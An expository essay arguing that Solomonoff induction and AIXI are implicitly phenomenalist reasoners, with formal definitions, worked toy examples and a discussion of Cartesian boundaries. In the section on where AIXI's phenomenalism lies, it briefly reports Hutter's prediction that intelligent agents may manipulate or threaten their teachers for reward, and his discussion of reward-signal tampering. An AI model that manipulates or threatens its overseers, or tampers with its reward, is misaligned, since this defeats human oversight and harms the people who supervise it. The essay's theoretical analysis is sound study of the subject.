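# Solomonoff Induction and AIXI as Implicitly Phenomenalist Reasoners

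## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Solomonoff induction, published by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions using those weights. AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an ideal agent that learns in the same way and then takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer can run either of them. Researchers study them as models of perfect learning from data with unlimited computing power, which is why people argue about their foundations. Critics have long complained that both treat the stream of inputs, rather than the physical world, as the object of knowledge.

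In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a robot with a webcam. (The dialogue also appears as *Solomonoff induction* on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations.) Each frame has 1920 by 1080 pixels at 32 bits per pixel, or about 66 million bits, and the camera delivers sixty frames a second. Together, the frames form a single string that grows by roughly four billion bits every second. A predictor receives this string, and its only task is to assign a probability to each possible continuation.

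If the robot is in a living room and a cat walks behind a sofa, a good predictor will give high probability to strings in which cat-coloured pixels appear at the other end of the sofa a moment later. The predictor may have a theory about the room, with a sofa in it and a cat that continues to exist while out of sight. Or its theory may be only about the bits, with a rule that patches of this sort tend to reappear at one column of the image after vanishing at another. Both theories could give the same predictions in this case, so we can't tell from a successful prediction which one the predictor has.

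### Strings, programs and probabilities

A bit string is a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of learning from data can be framed as continuing a string, including sorting objects into classes. A percept is one unit of input to a reasoner with senses. For AIXI, a percept is an observation together with a reward. The percept stream is the sequence of all percepts, past and future, coded as a string.

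A program is a list of instructions, and is itself a string. The usual mathematical model of whatever follows the instructions is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an endless tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Mathematicians generally accept that this simple machine can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine and imitates it, much as one laptop runs many programs.

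With a universal machine U in hand, one can measure how complex a string x is by the length of the shortest program p that prints it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A row of a thousand nines has a short program ("print 9 a thousand times"), but a thousand random digits have none that is much shorter than the digits themselves. The measure depends on U, and a contrived choice of machine can make any one string trivially simple. But if a short interpreter lets one machine run another's programs, complexity on the first exceeds complexity on the second by at most the length of the interpreter. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore ask for a "natural" machine, and concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

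Program length does not measure running time, memory use or how much a program describes. A part can therefore be far more complex than the whole, a fact both sides of the dispute rely on. A short program can print every possible book, but printing one particular book and nothing else takes about as much information as the book contains. In the Arbital dialogue, one character guesses that the laws of physics can be specified in a few kilobytes. Specifying one second of visual input from a pair of eyes could easily take more.

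Probabilities here are degrees of belief. A prior is the set of weights a reasoner gives its hypotheses before seeing any data, and the hypotheses with non-zero weight make up its hypothesis class. Solomonoff roughly halves the weight for each extra bit of program, so a program of length L gets 2^−L. If every string counted as a program, the weights would sum to more than one, since "0" and "1" each get a half and "01" gets a quarter. The standard fix is to allow only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another.

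When data arrive, Bayes' rule says how to revise the weights. Write w(ν) for the prior weight of a hypothesis ν, and ν(x) for the probability that ν gives to the data x. Then the new weight is

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / Σ w(ρ) · ρ(x)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis ρ in the class. Suppose a sensor reports only light or dark, and that two hypotheses are in play. "Light and dark alternate" takes 10 bits to write down, and "each report is a fair coin toss" takes 7. The coin starts out eight times as probable. If the reports do alternate, the first hypothesis gave each of them probability 1 and the coin gave each a half, so the coin loses a factor of two every time. After three reports the two are level. After ten, alternation leads by 128 to 1. A bit of program length and a bit of predictive success trade at par, which is much of the scheme's appeal.

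The reasoner need not pick a winner. It can average over all its hypotheses, each counted by its weight:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

and the probability that the symbol a comes next is ξ(xa) / ξ(x). Solomonoff's universal distribution is in essence this average with every program let in.

### What a hypothesis is about

In these formulas, a hypothesis only assigns probabilities to strings. Rathmanner and Hutter write that a complete hypothesis is a probability distribution over observations, given whatever came before, and that the mathematics does not require the mechanism people tend to picture behind the observations. For example, the hypothesis "a fair coin" is the rule that heads and tails each have probability one half, whatever the history. For Bayesian purposes, they see no difference between a hypothesis, a model and an environment. They add that, from a purely utilitarian point of view,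 only the predictions matter, not the models.

Yet the same treatise describes universal induction as a search for the true process that governs our entire reality, carried out over all possible worlds "in a certain sense". This description relies heavily on the qualifying phrase, because a distribution over observations is not a governing process unless someone shows how to get from the first to the second.

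The same question comes up in the Arbital dialogue, where Ashley, the sceptic, asks in what sense a program that gives probabilities to sequences is a way the world could be. Blaine, the enthusiast, answers with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next item in a run of ones and zeros. After M ones and N zeros, it puts the probability of another one at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). You could bet by this rule without any opinion about where the digits come from. You could also read it as describing a small world in which a billiard ball rolls to a random resting place on a table, more balls follow, and each new ball counts as a one or a zero depending on which side of the first it stops. Both readings give the same probabilities. Blaine concludes that no sharp border separates rules for predicting the world from rules for how the world behaves. Ashley objects that the map is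 not the territory, and Blaine retreats to the weaker claim that good ways of predicting are paired with worlds in which they work well.

### Phenomenalist and physicalist reasoners

A phenomenalist reasoner assigns probabilities to its percepts and models the world only to predict them. A physicalist reasoner assigns probabilities to physical worlds that contain the reasoner as a part. The term "phenomenalist" comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* describes phenomenalism as the view that physical objects are reducible to sensory experience or definable in terms of it. That is a doctrine about what objects are, and a reasoner can be phenomenalist in the sense used here even if neither it nor its designer holds the doctrine.

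Yudkowsky's dialogue illustrates the difference when its two characters translate the question "Will Canada invade the United States?" for a Solomonoff predictor. Blaine wants to give the predictor everything that has ever reached Ashley's eyes. Ashley then restates the question, and Blaine agrees, as how probable it is that those eyes will receive visual data encoding a headline that announces the invasion within the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years). Under this translation, an invasion that never affected what Ashley saw would have no probability of its own. Similarly, the predictor gives a probability that cat-coloured pixels will reappear, but any probability that the cat is behind the sofa has to come from inside the hypotheses, if it comes from anywhere.

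A physicalist reasoner starts with hypotheses about the physical world. It can ask directly where the cat is, but it must also explain how the physical world relates to its camera data. The laws of physics alone don't explain this. As Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), someone has to add rules that turn the basic quantities of a physical theory into, for instance, the values of pixels. They propose one form a physicalist reasoner might take. Its hypotheses are joint beliefs about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of computations, and the agent finds itself in the universe by working out on which inputs the universe runs the agent's own program. Other writers have called for bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to the reasoner's percepts and computations.

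Critics of AIXI often bring two further complaints, and these are easy to confuse with the charge of phenomenalism.

Kosoy and Appel break the Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's division of mind from matter, into two assumptions: that the universe divides cleanly into an agent and an environment, and that the two affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. A reasoner can accept both without being a phenomenalist. For example, software that tracks a cat through a living-room camera might keep a probability for each place the cat could be and a fixed formula for what the camera would show in each case. Its probabilities are about the room, but its model of the room leaves out the computer it runs on, so the boundary remains. (The software isn't a physicalist reasoner either, since a reasoner can fall outside both definitions.) A phenomenalist reasoner without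 the boundary is harder to picture, though not obviously incoherent. It might give probabilities only to percepts while allowing that whatever produces them can also rewrite its memory. Solomonoff induction and AIXI have both phenomenalism and the boundary, which is probably why critics move between the two without distinguishing them.

The other complaint is about values. An agent is solipsistic about values if it cares only about its own percepts. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, lists this trait as one of three indirect signs that AIXI is Cartesian, along with its inability to foresee its own death and its lack of interest in improving itself. It is a weak sign, because an agent's values can easily differ from its beliefs in this respect. A person who believes in atoms and galaxies but wants only pleasant sensations has a physicalist's beliefs and a solipsist's values, and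 Solomonoff induction has no goals at all. One commenter on the essay argues for the reverse combination. The commenter considers it a fatal mistake to base an agent's utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) only on a sensory channel, but says an agent inspired by Solomonoff could avoid this by scoring the states of its world model. The commenter also makes the much bolder prediction that this change would end the agent's trouble with modelling itself.

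### Three questions and one dispute

So there are three things to ask about any such reasoner, and a single reasoner may get a mixed set of answers.

- What do its probabilities range over?
- What do its hypotheses contain?
- What does its goal range over, if it has one?

By definition, the first answer for Solomonoff induction and AIXI is percept strings, which in AIXI's case depend on the actions taken. The third answer is nearly as easy to give, because Solomonoff induction only predicts and AIXI pursues a reward that it receives as part of each percept. The hypotheses are harder to classify because they can be any programs that print percepts. Some simulate a house with a cat in it and compute what a camera on the floor would record, while others only manipulate pixels. The definitions don't require either sort of program or specify which sort will get most of the weight.

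The claim is that Solomonoff induction and AIXI are phenomenalist reasoners. They assign probability only to strings of percepts, and a world enters their reasoning only as a machine for producing such strings. The phenomenalism, if it is there, is implicit, because nobody wrote it into them as a doctrine.

The main reply is that the shortest programs that print a stream of percepts like ours would have to simulate physics, so a predictor that starts with only percepts will end up giving most of its weight to theories of the physical world. On this view, percepts are only the evidence for hypotheses about the physical world.

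The dispute is therefore mainly about the first two questions. The claim starts from what the probabilities range over, and the reply starts from what the hypotheses contain. Each side could accept the other's starting point without giving up its own.

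## Solomonoff's predictor and monotone machines, 1964 to 1978

Solomonoff spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, recount an exchange there with John McCarthy, who thought that any mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that this did not cover predicting how a sequence will continue when you have only its beginning. McCarthy answered that if you saw a machine print the beginning and then keep printing, you would surely accept what came next as a reasonable guess. The discussion went no further. Solomonoff's later theory more or less applies McCarthy's answer to every possible machine at once, so that a hypothesis is a machine that prints the data and then keeps printing.

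### What Solomonoff proposed and what Levin made rigorous

In a 1960 report, Solomonoff assigned probability 2^−n to any sequence whose shortest program has n bits. Gács and Vitányi list the faults of this first attempt. If every binary string counts as a program, the probabilities sum to infinity. Each probability is a power of two, so the method cannot assign a 60 per cent chance of rain. And only the shortest program contributes to a sequence's probability, even if a thousand others are nearly as short.

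*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposes four models of induction. Each extrapolates a very long sequence of symbols that presumably contains all the available information. One model assigns prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. Another averages over computable probability distributions directly. Solomonoff had heuristic arguments that three of the four models were equivalent, but admitted that the paper contained few rigorous results. His first machines also needed markers to show where the input ended, which led to problems with infinite sums.

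Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the missing framework, first with Alexander Zvonkin in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970) and then in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin wanted a natural setting for studying complexity and randomness, and had a hard time with the informality of the 1964 paper. He wasn't trying to rescue Solomonoff's predictor, but what people now call Solomonoff's predictor is Levin's version.

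### Building the machine

Levin's form uses a monotone machine, a Turing machine with three tapes. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) give the now standard definition in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. The input tape is read-only and the output tape is write-only. The machine moves only forwards on both, so it can never erase an output bit. The third tape is a work tape, where the machine can move in both directions and read, write and erase.

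As a result, more input can only add to the output. Levin used this property to define what he called a process. If a process F gives an output for an input x, it also gives one for every beginning y of x, and F(y) is a beginning of F(x). The input needs no end marker. This suits a percept stream, which arrives a little at a time and has no last bit.

To get a universal monotone machine U, number all the monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and give each number i a code word I(i) that shows where it ends. U reads the code word and then treats the rest of its input as T_i would:

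U(I(i)p) = T_i(p)

Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, chooses each input bit for U by flipping a coin. The chance that the first L flips produce a particular program of L bits is 2^−L, which is why each extra bit halves a program's weight. The flips also provide the randomness for probabilistic hypotheses. A program that copies the rest of its input to the output represents the hypothesis of a fair coin, and Levin proved that for any computable probability distribution, some machine turns fair coin flips into outputs with that distribution.

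The universal distribution M gives each string x the probability that U's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over the minimal programs p for which U's output begins with x

A program is minimal for x if U prints all of x after reading it, but would not have without its last bit. This condition prevents double counting. If 00101 makes U print x, then so do 001010 and 001011, but any run of coin flips that starts with either of these also starts with 00101. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so at most one of them can come up in any run, and their probabilities add. The sum therefore never exceeds one, and it includes long programs as well as the shortest.

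### The missing probability

With an ordinary probability distribution μ, the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations add up to the probability of the string, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For M they add up to less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure. The difference comes from programs that make U print x and then nothing more, because U either halts or computes forever without printing. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1).

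No string escapes the shortfall. Wood and colleagues prove this by taking any program that prints x and putting in front of it an instruction to stop after as many bits as x has. The instruction costs only a limited number of extra bits, so programs that stop right after x always have some fixed share of the weight, which depends on the length of x. (Some later writers read the lost probability as the reasoner's death.)

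The shortfall can't be repaired by admitting only machines that never stop producing output. Sterkenburg's chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (March 2026) explains why, using an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. The predictor never learns to do well on this sequence. So no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, and an average over all the computable distributions can't itself be computable. If machines are allowed to stop producing output, however, a program can list them all, and the class of semimeasures they produce contains one, M, that covers all the others. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this to the theory of computation, where a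 universal member exists only once partial functions are allowed.

M is still not computable. One can approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever it prints x, but one never knows how much weight remains to be added. Semimeasures that a program can approximate in this way are called semicomputable.

M predicts with the same kind of ratio as ξ. After x, the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb) / M(x). Because of the shortfall, the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to slightly less than one. Solomonoff disliked this and preferred to divide by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), so that they sum to exactly one. Gács and Vitányi report that he had a long technical argument about it with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

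### A pendulum that makes no difference

Suppose that a machine prints something for only three programs, none of which is the beginning of another, and that it starts printing when it has read the whole program. (The lengths are far too short to be realistic.)

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator: print the opposite of the last bit | 5 bits | 4/128 | 010101… |
| Pendulum: simulate a pendulum and print which side it is on | 7 bits | 1/128 | 010101… |
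| Blip: print 010, then zeros for ever | 6 bits | 2/128 | 010000… |

The pendulum program keeps a position and a speed on its work tape, updates them by the laws of motion, and prints 0 when the bob is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The alternator keeps only the last bit on its work tape.

All three programs print 010, so M(010) = 7/128. The alternator and the pendulum go on to print 1, so M(0101) = 5/128, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 5/7. Without the pendulum program it would be 4/6. The pendulum program raises this probability only by adding its weight to the alternator's, so a second alternator of 7 bits would have the same effect.

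If the next bit is 1, the blip program drops out. The other two then share the weight four to one. No later observation can change that ratio, because the two programs always print the same bits, and Bayes' rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give different probabilities to the data. Programs pool their weight permanently only if their outputs never differ. If the pendulum had friction and its swings died away after a thousand bits, its output would eventually differ from the alternator's, and later bits would rule out one of them.

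M depends only on what the programs print, not on what the work tape represents. Someone who has the machine, and not just M, can inspect the individual programs and find that the pendulum has a fifth of the weight. But a second machine could have a 5-bit pendulum program and a 7-bit alternator program, which would give the pendulum four fifths of the weight, and still have the same M for every string. The two machines would make the same predictions, so one can't recover a degree of belief in the pendulum from M.

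### Dominance, loss and convergence

The case for M as a predictor rests on a property called dominance. Every program for U consists of a code word and an input for the machine it names, so one can sort the sum for M by machine. Write λ_i(x) for the probability that T_i, fed coin flips, prints an output beginning with x. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(I(i)) · λ_i(x)

Every term is positive or zero, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them. And since every semicomputable semimeasure ν is the λ_i of some machine (leaving aside its value for the empty string), it follows that

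M(x) ≥ 2^−k · ν(x) for every string x

where k is the length of that machine's code word. M can give a string less probability than ν does, but never less than a fixed fraction, however long the string.

This puts a limit on how much worse than ν the predictor M can do. The usual score is log loss: a prediction that gave probability P to the bit that actually came costs −log₂ P, which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for an even bet. Over a whole string the probabilities multiply, so the costs add up to −log₂ M(x) for M and −log₂ ν(x) for ν. By dominance, the first total exceeds the second by at most k bits. The stream may run for a minute or a century, and the bound is the same. (It is this bound that later writers apply to physical theories.)

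Suppose the stream in the example is 010101… for ever. A perfect predictor would have no loss. M has a total loss of log₂(128/5), or about 4.7 bits, and predicts perfectly from the fifth bit on. The loss is below the 5-bit bound given by the alternator's length because the pendulum program's weight adds to the probability M assigns to the stream. If a real pendulum produces the stream, the loss and the predictions are the same, but four fifths of the weight stays on a program with no pendulum in it.

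Solomonoff wanted a guarantee about the probabilities themselves. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a lecture, he recalls that the key came from a paper by David Willis that a journal asked him to review in 1968, and that took him about six months to understand. Willis had made the 1964 system exact, but had proved only that the ratio of the correct probability to the estimated one approaches one on average. Individual estimates could still be badly wrong. Solomonoff strengthened this into the convergence theorem, which he published in 1978. Suppose that a computable distribution μ, which takes b bits to describe, generates the stream. At each step, take the difference between the probability that μ gives to a 1 and the probability that the normalised M gives to it, and square it. The expected total of these squares over the entire stream is less than

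b · (ln 2) / 2, or about 0.35 · b

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total error is under 35, even if the stream has a trillion bits. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink, on the whole faster than 1/n after n bits. Solomonoff contrasts this with conventional statistics, where the total error grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The proof uses little beyond dominance, which limits the expected log of the ratio μ(x)/M(x) to b · ln 2. That log is a sum of one term for each bit, and each term is on average at least twice the squared error at that bit. Solomonoff notes in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that Gács later proved a version for the unnormalised M, with a larger constant.

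Gács and Vitányi illustrate convergence with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. M's probability for a 1 will approach one half on the odd bits, and its probability for the correct digit will approach one on the even bits. This is impressive for a method that started with no information about π, but it is a success only at predicting bits.

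The same is true of dominance and the bound on loss. All three results compare one assignment of probabilities to strings with another, regardless of how a machine arrives at its output. Wood and colleagues write that the method converges to the "true (generating) environment", but by "environment" they too mean only something that assigns probabilities to strings. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a paper on neural networks, derives the loss bound from dominance and similarly cautions that the result concerns the accuracy of the predicted probabilities and doesn't settle whether a representation preserves all the information that prediction needs.

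### One class of distributions, several descriptions

The formula that sorts M by machine also turns M, which came from a single machine and a coin, into a weighted average of semimeasures, and so into a Bayesian mixture like the ξ of the previous section. Wood and colleagues prove the converse, that a single machine fed coin flips can produce any mixture that gives some weight to every semicomputable semimeasure, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below. The construction splits each weight into powers of two and gives each piece of size 2^−k a code word of k bits, so that no code word is the beginning of another. (A standard theorem guarantees that there are enough code words if the weights sum to at most one.) The machine reads a code word and then imitates the machine belonging to it, so feeding it coin flips produces exactly the original mixture.

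So the two recipes define the same class of distributions, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Earlier authors had shown only that a distribution of either kind dominates every distribution of the other kind. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg extended the result by showing that the coin needn't be fair. Any computable source of random bits yields the same class, as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Sterkenburg calls the combined result a representation theorem.

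This matters when we read each program as a picture of a world. If M is described as a machine with a coin, it seems to contain many small worlds, each running on a work tape. The mixture description contains only ways of giving probabilities to strings, so the alternator and the pendulum become a single hypothesis with weight 5/128 and no pendulum in it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) goes further and introduces M as any semimeasure that dominates all the semicomputable ones, so its results on how fast the predictions improve start from a definition with no programs in it.

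We can't yet conclude that the worlds are an illusion, because the mixture can always be turned back into a machine whose programs have something on their work tapes. But the construction only requires a machine with the right output for each semimeasure, whatever is on its work tape. A defender of the picture could reply that scientists also face rival theories with the same predictions, and choose the simpler one. That is a fair reply, but it depends on program length being a guide to what exists, in addition to its role in the predictions, and M doesn't supply that assumption.

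### Simplicity and the choice of machine

Sterkenburg doubts that the greater weight Solomonoff induction gives to shorter programs makes it a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, as people often present it. If a biased coin generates the programs, a program's weight depends on which bits it contains as well as on how many, so weight no longer tracks length, yet the resulting distributions are the same. In his view, the one distinctive merit of these predictors is that they succeed on every computable source. Dominance proves this however the predictors are described, so he sees nothing clear for Occam's razor to add.

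The class of dominant semimeasures is wider than the class of Solomonoff distributions. Wood and colleagues construct one outside the narrower class by putting a fair bit in front of a dominant semimeasure, so that no probability is lost at the first step, whereas Solomonoff distributions lose some at every step. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes the same optimality properties to such semimeasures. Wood and colleagues had left open whether belonging to the narrower class brings any benefit.

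An advocate of simplicity can still reply that the constant in each bound is the length of a code word, so M learns quickly from a source with a short description and may learn very slowly from one with a long description. The size of the constant matters to anyone with a finite amount of data. This seems right, but the lengths depend on the universal machine, as the previous section explained, and more data may not remove this dependence. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma due to the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders say that computable approximations get around the fact that M is incomputable, and that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. They can't say both, because two computable approximations may never come to agree.

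Solomonoff wanted to keep the dependence on the choice of machine. In the lecture he calls it a "Necessary Feature", because choosing the machine is how users give the system their prior knowledge. If certain functions are likely to be useful for a problem, users can add them to the machine's instruction set, which shortens the programs that use them. A poor choice slows learning, but M's predictions eventually become accurate.

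That last assurance applies only to predictions. A machine with the laws of motion built in might well give the pendulum more weight than the alternator, while one with an instruction for flipping bits would do the reverse. Both would soon predict the stream perfectly, but they would differ as much about the pendulum after a billion bits as they did at the start, because the two programs output the same bits.

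## AIXI and chronological environments, 2000 to 2005

Solomonoff's predictor reads a stream it cannot affect. In chess, by contrast, what you see next depends partly on your own move. Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions to maximize total payoff, deals with such cases, but it assumes the agent knows the probabilities governing its environment. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced these unknown probabilities with a version of Solomonoff's distribution in which percepts can depend on actions. He called the resulting agent AIξ and later AIXI, and a series of papers on it led to a book in 2005.

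### Taking turns

Agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent performs an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept e_k, made up of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles. In chess, for example, each cycle might be one move, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 at all other times. An agent that maximized only its next reward would play badly, so it has to plan ahead.

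*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes the agent's percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't access. Their roles are symmetrical except for the reward, which makes one of them the agent. Hutter justifies this asymmetry by saying that people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate to the agent what is good.

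### What counts as an environment

A hypothesis now has to give the probability of each series of percepts for every series of actions the agent might take. The notation is

ν(e₁…e_k ∥ a₁…a_k)

where the double bar can be read as "if the agent does". A chronological environment is a program or distribution of this kind in which each percept depends only on the actions and percepts up to that time. If two series of actions agree for the first k cycles, ν must give the same probabilities to the first k percepts, whatever the agent does afterwards. The corresponding machine reads a_k, prints e_k, and only then reads a_{k+1}.

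To see why the machine isn't allowed to read ahead, imagine a program that turns on a light in cycle 1 if and only if the agent will press the right-hand button in cycle 2. If the light comes on, the agent should revise its weights before choosing its next action, but it can't tell whether the program predicted the light correctly, because that depends on the action it is about to choose. Pressing the left-hand button would refute the program retroactively, as if the choice were evidence about the past. The chronological rule prevents this by requiring every hypothesis to fix its percept before the agent acts again.

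The universal mixture over these environments has the same form as M:

ξ(e₁…e_k ∥ a₁…a_k) = Σ 2^−length(q)

The sum runs over the programs q that make a universal chronological machine print e₁…e_k when it reads a₁…a_k. As with M, we can also write ξ as a weighted average, here over all semicomputable chronological environments, and its probabilities again sum to less than one because programs may stop. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) counts random environments as mixtures of deterministic ones, so they need no separate treatment.

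Solomonoff's convergence theorem carries over to ξ with much the same proof, in which Hutter describes the actions as "pure spectators".

That doesn't guarantee much reward. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the two actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of doing well, however well it learns. A predictor can recover from a wrong guess, but this agent learns which environment it is in only after its first action has fixed all its later rewards.

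### AIXI's equation

In cycle k, with the actions and percepts of the earlier cycles already fixed, AIXI chooses

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ∥ a₁…a_m)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the total weight of the programs that would produce a particular complete history, including the part that has already happened. Programs that got any past percept wrong contribute nothing, so AIXI learns only through this factor. The bracket in front of it is the reward AIXI would receive from now until the end of its life in that history.

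The innermost sum, over e_m, adds up the weighted rewards for every possible last percept. The max to its left picks the last action that makes this sum largest. The equation repeats these two steps for each earlier cycle, back to the present. The "arg max" at the front means the action that gives the maximum, rather than the maximum itself. Dividing by the weight of the history so far would give the true expected reward, but that weight is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

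The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI will see e_k before it chooses a_{k+1}, so it can plan an action for each possible percept. AIXI's only free parameters are the universal machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime m.

### Two buttons and two cycles

Suppose AIXI runs for two cycles and can press a left or a right button in each. It considers only two programs, again with unrealistically short lengths.

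| Environment | Length | Weight | If left | If right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 3 bits | 2/16 | dark, reward 2 | dark, reward 0 |
| Live | 4 bits | 1/16 | dark, reward 2 | light, reward 5 |

Dead starts out twice as probable as Live. Pressing left gives a reward of 2 for certain, and pressing right gives a reward of 5 with probability 1/3, or about 1.67 on average. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would press left.

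AIXI works backwards from the second cycle. If it presses left first, both programs return the same percept, so it learns nothing and its best second action is to press left again. Pressing left twice gives a total reward of 4 in either environment, which contributes (2/16 + 1/16) · 4 = 12/16.

If the agent presses right first, it can tell from the percept which environment it is in. After darkness and no reward, only Dead remains possible, so it presses left and finishes with 0 + 2 = 2. After the light and a reward of 5, only Live remains possible, so it presses right again and finishes with 10. The weighted sum is (2/16) · 2 + (1/16) · 10 = 14/16.

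Since 14/16 is larger than 12/16, AIXI presses right. (Dividing both by the total weight of 3/16 gives expected rewards of about 4.67 and 4.) If the light comes on, this rules out Dead and raises the probability of Live from 1/3 to 1, so AIXI presses right again. If AIXI had to fix both actions in advance, its best plan would be to press left twice. Pressing right first is worthwhile because AIXI can choose its second action after seeing the result, and it does this without a separate rule telling it to explore.

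### Where the phenomenalism is

The example didn't specify what was behind the buttons. Live might be a program that simulates a battery, some wires and a bulb, or a small table of responses. The predictions would be the same either way, as with the pendulum and the alternator. Hutter defines AIXI in two ways, one that sums over programs and one that uses only the probabilities of percepts, and reports that both choose the same actions. So a program affects what AIXI does only through the percepts it returns.

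Actions make the hypotheses richer than Solomonoff's. If an agent always presses left, Dead and Live give it the same percept stream, but AIXI treats them as different environments because they would respond differently to the right button. AIXI's first move depends on this difference. AIXI therefore has beliefs about what it would perceive if it acted in ways that it never will, though these are still beliefs about percepts.

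Decision theory usually assigns values to states of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. AIXI instead uses the complete history of actions and percepts as the state. Hutter points out that each state therefore occurs at most once in the agent's life. Two histories that leave a room in the same condition count as different states, and no variable in the equation represents the condition of the room.

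AIXI's goal is also defined over percepts, because the reward r_k is part of the percept e_k. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its battery level with marks from a teacher. The equation includes the rewards AIXI receives, but has no term for the battery or the teacher's opinion. In the 2003 paper, Hutter expects that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten their teachers to get more reward. He also considers whether AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly, and thinks it would probably resist because of the long-term consequences, as most people do with hard drugs. This prediction is about which policy yields the most reward, so it doesn't imply that AIXI values the battery itself.

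The definition doesn't restrict the contents of the programs to percepts, so they can also model objects such as batteries and bulbs. Hutter writes that AIXI learns models of the world in the form of short programs, that these constitute its knowledge, and that "Any ontology is implicit in these programs." (An ontology is an inventory of what exists.) AIXI is phenomenalist in how it compares and uses the programs, which it does only through their percepts.

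### Actions that no hypothesis explains

AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions. Hutter noted in 2000 that ξ is a probability distribution over the agent's inputs, not its outputs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, likewise stress that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. In the example, the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 1 separately for each button AIXI could press.

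As a result, AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence. When it presses right, the odds stay at two to one in favour of Dead until the percept arrives. A person might reason that whoever built them to like right-hand buttons probably also wired those buttons up. AIXI can't reason this way because its actions enter each program as free inputs, so it has no hypotheses about where they come from.

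AIXI's definition requires this Cartesian boundary. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

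The definition of Solomonoff's predictor doesn't require a similar boundary, although people usually picture the predictor reading the stream from outside. The definition includes no actions, just one string, and the hypotheses have to account for every symbol. The string could include readings from the predictor's own hardware or a record of its forecasts, and M would assign probabilities to these symbols like any others. (The convergence theorem might no longer apply, since forecasts that no program can compute might be influencing the stream.) So AIXI inherits its phenomenalism from Solomonoff, while the strict boundary comes from Hutter's way of adding actions. Later variants that also predict their own actions, such as those of Wyeth and Hutter and those in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), remove the boundary but keep the percepts.

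### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI is incomputable, as expected of an agent built on an incomputable predictor. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. If the agent ever does something else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on.

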